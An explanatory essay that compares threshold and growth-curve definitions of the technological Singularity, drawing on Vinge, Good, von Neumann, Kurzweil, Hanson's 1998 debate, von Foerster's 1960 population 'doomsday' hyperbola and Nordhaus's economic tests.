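# The Singularity defined by superhuman intelligence rather than by a date

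## What is meant by the Singularity?

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a predicted turning point in history after which technology develops too fast, or in ways too strange, for humans as they are now to follow. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence to cause it, but they disagree on what it is.

Under the threshold definition, the Singularity comes when minds greater than ours exist, whenever that happens. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Under the growth definition, the Singularity is a point on the curve of some measured quantity, such as population, computing power or economic output, so it has a date. The best-known date is 2045, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil set in *The Singularity Is Near*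 (2005) based on trends in information technology.

In October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a speech he had just given to economists, bankers and policymakers at an International Monetary Fund meeting (*Import AI 477*, Clark 2026). He said that "the singularity is here" and quoted Vinge's essay in support. Under the threshold definition, whether he is right depends on what machines can do, whereas someone who takes 2045 to be part of the word's meaning can reply that he is nineteen years early.

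Ray Kurzweil does not rely purely on the growth definition. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, describes an event, the merging of human brains with AI, and dates it using long-term trends. This event differs from Vinge's. In Kurzweil's 2005 account, machines match and then far surpass human intelligence, but he calls that stage only a precursor, while the threshold definition would count it as the Singularity itself.

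### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value, becomes infinite or stops behaving smoothly. For example, the function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. A finite-time singularity occurs when a quantity grows without bound as time approaches a particular date.

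An idealised bouncing ball has a singularity if it loses the same fraction of its energy at every bounce. Each bounce then lasts a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many bounces fit into a few seconds, and the number of bounces per second goes to infinity. A real ball settles on the floor, so the infinity marks the moment when the model stops describing the ball.

Physicists tend to interpret their own singularities the same way. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that matter collapsing into a black hole ends in a singularity, where the path of anything falling in stops after a finite time and cannot be continued. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), it is common to conclude that the theory, rather than the physical world, has broken down at that point. Similarly, in Newton's theory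 the gravitational potential of a point particle becomes infinite at zero distance, and nobody takes that for a fact about nature. Some physicists and philosophers, however, accept the singularities of general relativity as real features of the universe.

A black hole also has an event horizon, which writers on the Singularity often confuse with the black hole's singularity. The horizon is a boundary, and light inside it cannot escape. General relativity works at the horizon, but an outside observer receives no information from beyond it.

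The strict growth definition borrows from mathematics the idea of a curve that goes to infinity at a date. The threshold definition borrows from physics the idea of a theory that stops working, and Vinge's descriptions of the Singularity fit it without involving a quantity that becomes infinite. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". A decade earlier, in the magazine *Omni*, he had compared the arrival of greater intelligences to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the *Omni* passage in its *Singularity* entry.

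Kurzweil gave the best-known date for the Singularity, but he does not claim that a mathematical singularity will occur then. In 2005 he compared the Singularity to an event horizon, which is hard to see past. In 2024 he called the word a metaphor for our inability to comprehend so radical a change, and he denied that rates of change would ever become infinite. His forecast relies on exponential growth, which does not reach infinity at any finite date.

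### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays constant. Exponential growth can be slow. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and doubles about every 70 years. By the rule of thumb he uses, computing capacity doubles every 18 months, which gives 33 doublings in fifty years, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. Both follow the same mathematical curve on different timescales.

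In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink so quickly that the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. For example, two quantities might both start at 1 and double in the first ten years. One keeps doubling every ten years, while the other takes 5 years for its next doubling, then 2.5, then 1.25, with the time halving at each step.

| Years from the start | Doubles every 10 years | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
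|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | no value |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value |

The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … approaches 20 but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years. The tenth doubling ends about a week before the twenty years are up.

The exponential quantity follows the formula x = 2^(t/10), where t is the number of years, and has a finite value at every date. The hyperbolic quantity follows x = 20/(20 − t). As t approaches 20, the denominator approaches zero, which produces the same kind of singularity as in 1/x. For t = 30 the formula gives −2, but this is not a meaningful forecast because the model stops applying at year 20.

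The difference comes from feedback. The exponential quantity always grows at about 7% a year. In the hyperbolic case, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, from 5% a year at the start to 10% once the quantity reaches 2 and 20% once it reaches 4.

Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. Suppose the doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually passes any limit, so the quantity grows faster than exponentially yet stays finite at every date. Felten makes the same general observation in a post for Princeton CITP. He adds that he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence, and that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time.

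That last claim is too strong. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment under the post that population growth had once run at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates, the doubling time fell from roughly 70,000 years to 70. Christiano's figures are round numbers, but they describe faster-than-exponential growth over a very long period. They do not make an infinite population any more possible, and Christiano expected resource limits to stop growth rates from rising indefinitely.

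An exponential curve has no special point, because every stretch looks like every other after a change of scale. Any date taken from it therefore depends on a level that somebody has picked. The exponential quantity in the table passes 1,000 after about 100 years and a million after about 200, and nothing in the curve favours either. Kurzweil picked such a level for 2045, when he predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. A hyperbolic curve does specify a date, but the model becomes useless at that point.

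### Three ideas and a process

The word "Singularity" has been used for three ideas. The first is that technology will produce superhuman intelligence, whether in machines, computer networks or enhanced people. The second is that technical progress builds on itself, so each stage arrives sooner than the one before. The third is that beyond some point, people today cannot foresee, or perhaps even understand, what happens. A writer can easily shift from one idea to another, because superhuman intelligence would be a reason to expect both faster progress and a less predictable future.

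On the threshold definition, the Singularity is the arrival of the first greater-than-human mind. An "intelligence explosion" may follow, but it is a separate event. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined that term in 1965 for a process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones in turn, until human intelligence is far behind. If a machine outthought every living person but failed, after decades of trying, to build anything more intelligent than itself, the Singularity would have happened without an intelligence explosion.

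Not everyone distinguishes the singularity from the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" for the explosion itself, whether or not anything diverges to infinity. News reports can do the same. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", the reporter Max Zahn explained the word in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. That is closer to Good's process than to Vinge's event, since a system might help to improve its own design well before it surpasses people in general.

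### Definition, forecast and causal claim

In his essay, Vinge defines the Singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, whenever that happens. His predictions about its timing and effects are separate from this definition. He writes that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. He also claims that once such intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid and will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities, at shorter and shorter intervals.

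Different evidence bears on Vinge's forecast and on his claim that a greater-than-human mind would speed up science. If no such mind exists when 2031 begins, his forecast was wrong, but his definition and his causal claim are unaffected. If such a mind does exist and science continues at its old pace, the causal claim was wrong, but the Singularity has still happened by his definition.

A definition cannot turn out false in this way, though it can be vague if nobody can tell whether a given mind qualifies. It can also serve no purpose. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the Extropians, a futurist movement whose FAQ once defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it begins to slow down. Yudkowsky asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. In his view,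 a thesis needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition, and the Extropians' definition came with neither.

The growth definition makes it harder to separate the definition from the forecast. If the Singularity is the date at which a certain curve goes to infinity, then fitting the curve already makes a forecast, and new data that shift the curve also shift the Singularity. If the word meant only the year 2045, a prediction that the Singularity will arrive could not be wrong. Kurzweil avoids this problem by tying the year to a transformation that he describes in some detail, so his date can be wrong.

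In his speech, Clark describes the singularity as a future in which AI systems speed up scientific and technical progress so drastically that humans struggle to keep up. In Vinge's essay, that speed-up is a consequence of greater-than-human intelligence, not part of the definition. As evidence, Clark cites AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem (a famous prize question about the equations of fluid flow) and drugs now in trials that AI systems largely designed. These results are fairly direct evidence on whether science is getting faster, but less direct evidence on whether minds greater than ours exist, because a large number of systems no cleverer than a good human researcher could also speed up science.

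## Who defined the Singularity by superhuman intelligence?

Vernor Vinge defined the Singularity by superhuman intelligence, first in a magazine column in 1983 and then at length in his 1993 essay. The essay names two forerunners. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have used the word for a turning point in history, and I. J. Good described a superhuman machine and what would follow from building one.

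### Von Neumann's remark

Von Neumann died in February 1957, and his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote an obituary for the American Mathematical Society. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These changes made history seem to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

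A single sentence is weak evidence for a theory. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann on whether people will go on valuing abstract science, but he puts no quotation marks around the singularity remark. He does not say which of the two men chose the word, when they talked, or how soon they expected the turning point, and he does not mention intelligent machines in connection with it. Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, warning that it was "written in haste", though he then had more than a month to revise it.

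"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. Near one, a function comes close to every possible value, over and over, and approaches no limit, whereas 1/x simply grows towards infinity near zero. Ulam may or may not have intended this meaning. On the next page of the obituary, he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Such an extension breaks down at a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two phrases, but together they suggest a point beyond which a forecaster can no longer extrapolate from history, which is close to what Vinge later meant by "singularity".

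Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in 1993 and remarked that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of "normal progress", not superhuman minds. He repeated the point in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He said that he and von Neumann both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but that for him the fundamental reason was that technology creates something smarter than a human.

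That is a fair reading of von Neumann's sentence, which mentions only technology and the way people live. But he may well have had thinking machines in mind, since he spent his last years on a theory of automata and took a close interest in the nervous system. His remark does not fit the strict growth definition either, because it names no quantity to plot and no date.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

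Good worked on his idea for years before he published its best-known form. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, Good (1959) argued that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might happen. He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, at many times the expense, and slightly more money would produce "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical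 one. Science would then develop explosively, which Good explained in a note meant far faster than any science had developed before.

The famous version is from Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

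People often quote the passage without the proviso. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, a page of extracts from the paper, leaves it out. The proviso makes a large difference, because a machine that people couldn't control might be their last invention because it stopped them from making more. The proviso is also a little circular, since Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, but they could rely on its advice only if it was already fairly docile.

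Most of the paper concerns other subjects. In his opening summary, Good introduced a theory of how the brain works, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, and said he believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He thought humanity's survival depended on building the first ultraintelligent machine early. The flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964* reproduces his remark that writers outside science fiction seldom made the point about a last invention.

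Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. His criticism is reasonable for the passage he quoted but less fair to Good's work as a whole. In the 1959 lecture, Good had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

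Good's definition is narrower than Vinge's. It covers only machines, and the machine must far surpass every human at every intellectual activity. Good considered a biological alternative in 1962. He wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women, although he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

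### Vinge's definition

Vinge recalled in the *Locus* interview that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote in the column, as quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, and when this happens, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity". The column already ties the word to an event, the creation of greater intelligence, and includes no date beyond "soon" and no measurements.

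Vinge first encountered the problem as a novelist. He wrote in *Omni* that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible to write, because greater intelligences would have changed the world beyond understanding long before then. He said that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for readers to follow the plot. Ten years later, he described this problem as an "opaque wall" across the future.

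Vinge presented the 1993 essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. In it, Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
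- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the human mind already solves the hardest problems. He suggested allowing teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, and wrote that progress on the internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

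Including teams makes the definition broader but also harder to apply. Vinge estimated that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If the team's score counted, someone might say the Singularity had happened by 1993, but Vinge plainly did not think it had.

A machine that only matched human intelligence would not meet the definition, but Vinge wrote that if people could build one, there was "little doubt" that they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. The philosopher Max More later disagreed. He found human-level AI fairly plausible and superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he had met found the human-level machine harder to believe in than the step after it.

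The essay's wording mostly supports the threshold definition. Vinge uses "this event" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence when he gives his dates, and he uses the same phrase when he asks what the consequences would be and when he proposes calling it a singularity. He also calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity and says that without it we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

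Later in the same essay, however, Vinge refers to "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". If the runaway is essential, a superhuman mind that could not build a better one would not bring about a Singularity. Vinge expected the first superhuman mind to start the runaway almost at once, so he had little reason to choose between defining the Singularity by that mind's arrival and defining it by the runaway. His later statements favour the arrival. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, described the transition as the development of "creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans" and did not mention a runaway in that description.

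### The analogy with natural selection

Vinge supported his claim about faster progress with an analogy from evolution. He argued that animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Under natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator", meaning that a species tests a design by living or dying with it. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would take us into a regime as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

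The analogy explains why a new kind of mind might matter more than another useful invention. But it rests on a single precedent, and it concerns speed, while Vinge thought the more profound kind of superhumanity would involve more than a faster human-like mind.

### Why the dates are forecasts

Vinge based his forecast of 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The forecast depended on how much hardware a mind needs, and experts disagreed widely about that. At an August 1992 workshop that Vinge described, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. If so, computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

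If computing power doubled every 18 months, a thousandfold gap would close in about fifteen years, around 2007, and a ten-billionfold gap in about fifty, around 2042. The size of the gap therefore changes the expected date by 35 years without changing the definition.

Vinge accepted that "maybe it won't happen at all". He thought that if the brain was as powerful as the second minority suspected, hardware might stop improving early in the 21st century because people could not automate the design work. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with comments he added in 2003. It includes what he had come to see as the strongest argument against a Singularity, that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still fail to organise it. He summarised this in a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves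 only with the logarithm of the hardware's power.

Under that law, each doubling of computing power adds the same amount to what software can do. Going from 1 unit of computing power to 2 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Computing power could grow exponentially for decades while the machines improved only linearly, and a superhuman mind might never appear. But in the same comments, Vinge wrote that he still found his range of dates reasonable.

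Both of Good's predicted dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and in 1965 he wrote that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The 1978 guess was wrong. The later forecast is harder to score, since someone who gives events a 55% chance should expect almost half of them not to happen. Neither miss affects his 1965 definition, which can still be used to judge whether a machine built today is ultraintelligent.

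### The 1998 discussion

By the late 1990s, the Singularity had become popular among futurists, but the economist Robin Hanson thought their conversations wandered too much to test the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. They included Good and the biologist Gunther Stent, whose prediction of an end to progress Vinge had cited as the alternative to a Singularity. Thirteen people sent commentaries, but Good and Stent did not. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list in September 1998.

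In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. First, superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. Second, it would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this a limited notion. He considered very rapid progress, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named "Verticality", just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

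The second point is milder than Vinge's earlier claim. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's collection of predictions, he explained the name by saying that things beyond the Singularity are "completely unknowable". In 1998 his commentators criticised this claim more often than any other. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument for it, although his intuition still favoured it, and he defended the milder version as very credible.

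He also denied that anything would become infinite. He wrote to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that his version of a singularity implied no such thing, and he conceded to another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that the false suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He had meant only the sense he took from general relativity, in which a simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it. He liked "the transcendence" as an alternative name, apart from its religious associations.

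On the mailing list, Hanson disputed Vinge's repeated claim that progress would speed up because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. He replied that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the past century with little effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) answered that the world's computers might still have too little total power to make a difference. Hanson accepted that possibility but calculated that even an economy driven by computing power would double only about every two years. That would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. His historical objections weaken the analogy with natural selection because they show no simple relationship between processor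 speed and the rate of progress.

Two other participants, Damien Sullivan and Michael Lorrey, questioned whether the Singularity was a future event. Sullivan argued that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, it had already happened. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them, so he argued that language, money and law had already joined people into superhuman intelligences. Lorrey argued that the Singularity would never happen because people would see further ahead as they became more intelligent, so it would recede from them like a horizon.

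Sullivan's argument is a problem for a definition that counts networks and their users. Lorrey's argument works only against a definition based on what observers can foresee. A standard based on the intelligence of present-day humans, as in Vinge's 2005 talk, doesn't change when people improve. Vinge agreed that somebody who became greater than human would regard the change as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a difference like that between a chimpanzee and a human, and because he doubted that somebody who went through such a change would still be the same person.

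When Vinge posted his two points to the list on 16 September, Hanson replied the same day that he had been wrong to expect a concept specific enough to keep a discussion focused. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but that these were not part of his concept and he would not elaborate on or defend them.

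This summary of the concept is nearly right, though it omits the claim that the changes would be harder to understand than earlier ones. Whether the concept's lack of detail is a fault depends on what the term is used for, and Hanson wanted a testable thesis about economic growth.

Hanson's other charge, that Vinge did not defend those views, is harder to answer. In his message of 16 September, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood. He put an extremely sudden transition first, followed by a future in which no Singularity happens because people never learn to manage complex software. He gave no argument for this order and called betting on it "really foolish".

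## How do growth curves define the Singularity and give it a date?

Two well-known dates come from growth curves. A hyperbola fitted to world population gives a day in November 2026, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from an exponential curve of computing power. Economists have also looked for signs that growth is about to depart from its long-run trend.

### The population hyperbola of 1960

On 4 November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to its subtitle, human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The paper is the clearest case of the strict growth definition because it derives the date directly from the data, although it has nothing to do with machine intelligence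 and uses the word "singularity" only in the mathematical sense.

The authors began with the standard equation for a population of size N:

dN/dt = aN

Here a is the growth rate, or births minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and space. The population then levels off along an S-shaped logistic curve, as a fruit fly population does in a milk bottle.

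Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed the opposite for humans. People can communicate, so they can form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming natural hazards. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. Solving the equation gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date, K is another constant and t₀ is "doomsday", when the denominator reaches zero. If k equals 1, this is an ordinary hyperbola.

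The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that matched them best. They found k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, which falls in mid-November 2026. The formula is therefore

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, a close match over two millennia. According to the paper's calculations, Napoleon could have used the evidence of his day to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

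At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained, so the formula divides 179 billion by 66.87 to the power 0.99, which is about 64. The result is 2.8 billion, slightly below the real population of about 3 billion. At the start of 2020, with 6.87 years left, the formula gives 27 billion, more than three times the real population.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions, approximate) |
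|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The formula gives about 2 trillion people a month before the predicted date and an infinite number on the date itself. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the real population at around 8.3 billion, and it did not become infinite when the date passed.

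### When and why the fit failed

For three decades the forecast held up well, and if anything the population grew faster than predicted. Stuart Umpleby, a researcher at George Washington University, lists two follow-ups in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says it began falling behind around 1993. The two accounts hardly conflict, because the actual population was almost equal to the formula's figure at that point.

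The formula's growth rate stopped matching the real one much earlier than its population total did. Under the formula, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at slightly over 2% in the 1960s and then fell to about 1% by 2020. It dropped below the formula's rate in the 1970s, but the population was by then far enough above the formula's total to stay above it for roughly twenty more years. During that time, anyone who checked only the total would have missed that the model's central assumption had failed.

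The assumption was that a larger population would keep growing faster. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation does not allow for this, but the paper's last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding population steady, and estimates that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then.

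The authors were also less serious about the exact date than the title suggests. Cohen pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the published margin of error was five and a half years either way. The complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster. He describes it as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a population that can change its behaviour, and as a call to act before the planet's limits stopped the growth. The text supports his account, since the authors ran their formula backwards for fun and found that the first human would have lived 200 billion years ago, far longer than the age of the universe.

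The fit fails even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the end of its margin of error. With t₀ set to 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 15 billion people for 2020, almost twice the real number. It failed because the feedback stopped, well before people ran out of room.

Hyperbolic growth has since reappeared in models where AI systems, rather than people, supply the feedback. One such study, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), opens by noting that von Foerster's date was a month away and world population was still finite.

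### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that evolution and technology progress exponentially, because people and natural processes use the results of each stage to create the next. In 2005 he supported it with many indicators, including computer memory capacity, microprocessor speed, the cost of DNA sequencing, internet traffic and the number of nanotechnology patents. He also cited brain research, writing that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year and that databases of brain scans were growing at about the same pace.

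Most of these indicators measure what technology can do per second or per dollar. None measures intelligence, so he needed a way to express computing power in terms of human brains. He estimated that one brain performs about 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) calculations per second, and that all human brains together, assuming ten billion people, perform about 10²⁶.

Kurzweil then projected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as the whole human race. A trillion dollars a year of worldwide spending on computing would buy a billion such machines, with a total of 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total. On this basis he set the date at 2045, describing the Singularity as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability".

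Kurzweil projected that the capacity of new machines would overtake that of all living human brains in the early 2030s, and he could have dated the Singularity to then. He chose a later date because he didn't think the earlier stage would change human capability profoundly enough. His date therefore depends on a reasonable judgement about what matters.

The date depends on how far machine intelligence must exceed human capacity, and the effect can be estimated from Kurzweil's timeline as reported by the German computing magazine Computerwoche. In that timeline, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2020 and a thousand brains' worth in 2030, which is one doubling a year. Reaching 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045 requires a further ten-millionfold increase in fifteen years, or one doubling about every eight months. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes between six and seven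 years. Setting the threshold at a million times human capacity instead of a billion would therefore move the Singularity to around 2038, while setting it at a trillion would move it to around 2051. The jacket of Kurzweil's book mentions an intelligence "trillions of times more powerful than it is today".

The shortening from twelve months to eight also means the forecast is faster than exponential. Kurzweil's explanation is that as chips improve, the industry's budget grows, which pays for faster improvement. He calls this "double" exponential growth. It is steeper than ordinary exponential growth but still finite at every date, so it doesn't give the Singularity a natural date either.

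Kurzweil's definition includes more than computing power. In the timeline, 2045 is when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, and when nobody can tell human biology from human technology any longer. The book's jacket calls the merging of people and machines "the essence of the Singularity". A graph of calculations per dollar is fairly indirect evidence for these claims about how people will live.

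The 2024 sequel kept the year 2045 and the merger with machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as predicting that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. In 2005, the factor of a billion compared one year's new computing with all the human brains then alive. The later version applies it to people's own intelligence, which is a much stronger claim and harder to measure.

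Kurzweil has also made forecasts that are easier to check. He wrote in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and it happened in 1997. In 2010 he put his overall accuracy at 86%, although *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Some forecasts have clearly failed. In 2005 he expected billions of tiny robots to scan working brains from the inside during the 2020s and help researchers recreate human intelligence in software. No such robots exist, and developers built today's strongest AI systems by training large networks on data instead, so a forecast of what machines will do can be roughly right even when the predicted method is wrong.

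The neuroscientist David Linden objected to the brain-scanning argument. He accepted that scientists might be collecting data exponentially but argued that their understanding grew only linearly. In genetics, for example, the cost of reading a genome had collapsed without a comparable gain in knowledge of what genes do. His objection applies to most of the indicators on Kurzweil's list, because they measure growth in the inputs to research, and exponential growth in inputs may produce much slower growth in results.

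### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A growth definition can use economic growth, without requiring infinite growth or measuring computing power. In a comment on Felten's post for Princeton CITP, Paul Christiano asked whether the world economy might one day grow by 10% or even 100% a year. He thought most people would count a very large rise in growth rates as a singularity.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel prize-winning economist William Nordhaus asks whether information technology is about to cause a sharp break in the growth trend. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he uses six empirical tests. Each checks for a change that should occur in the economy as a singularity approaches.

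One test is whether growth in productivity, the amount the economy produces from a given quantity of labour and other inputs, is speeding up. It should be if computers are beginning to make everything else improve faster. Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing down.

Another test is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software rather than to workers. It should approach 100% near a singularity. In most economies, the number of workers limits growth because more machines are of little use without people to run them. If machines could do the workers' jobs, this limit would disappear. Owners could spend the income from their machines on more machines, and wages would become a shrinking part of national income.

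A trend of this kind can be extrapolated to a date. If, hypothetically, capital received 40% of income and its share rose by half a percentage point a year, the share would reach 100% after 120 years. A test can therefore find a trend toward a singularity that is still a long way off. Nordhaus concluded from his actual tests that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

That is at least 55 years later than Kurzweil's date, though both men looked at the same technology. They disagree because Kurzweil measured how fast computers improve, while Nordhaus measured how much that improvement changes the rest of the economy. Nordhaus's evidence is more direct for a definition based on economic growth, because growth may not change much if computers get a thousand times cheaper but firms still need the same number of builders, nurses and managers.

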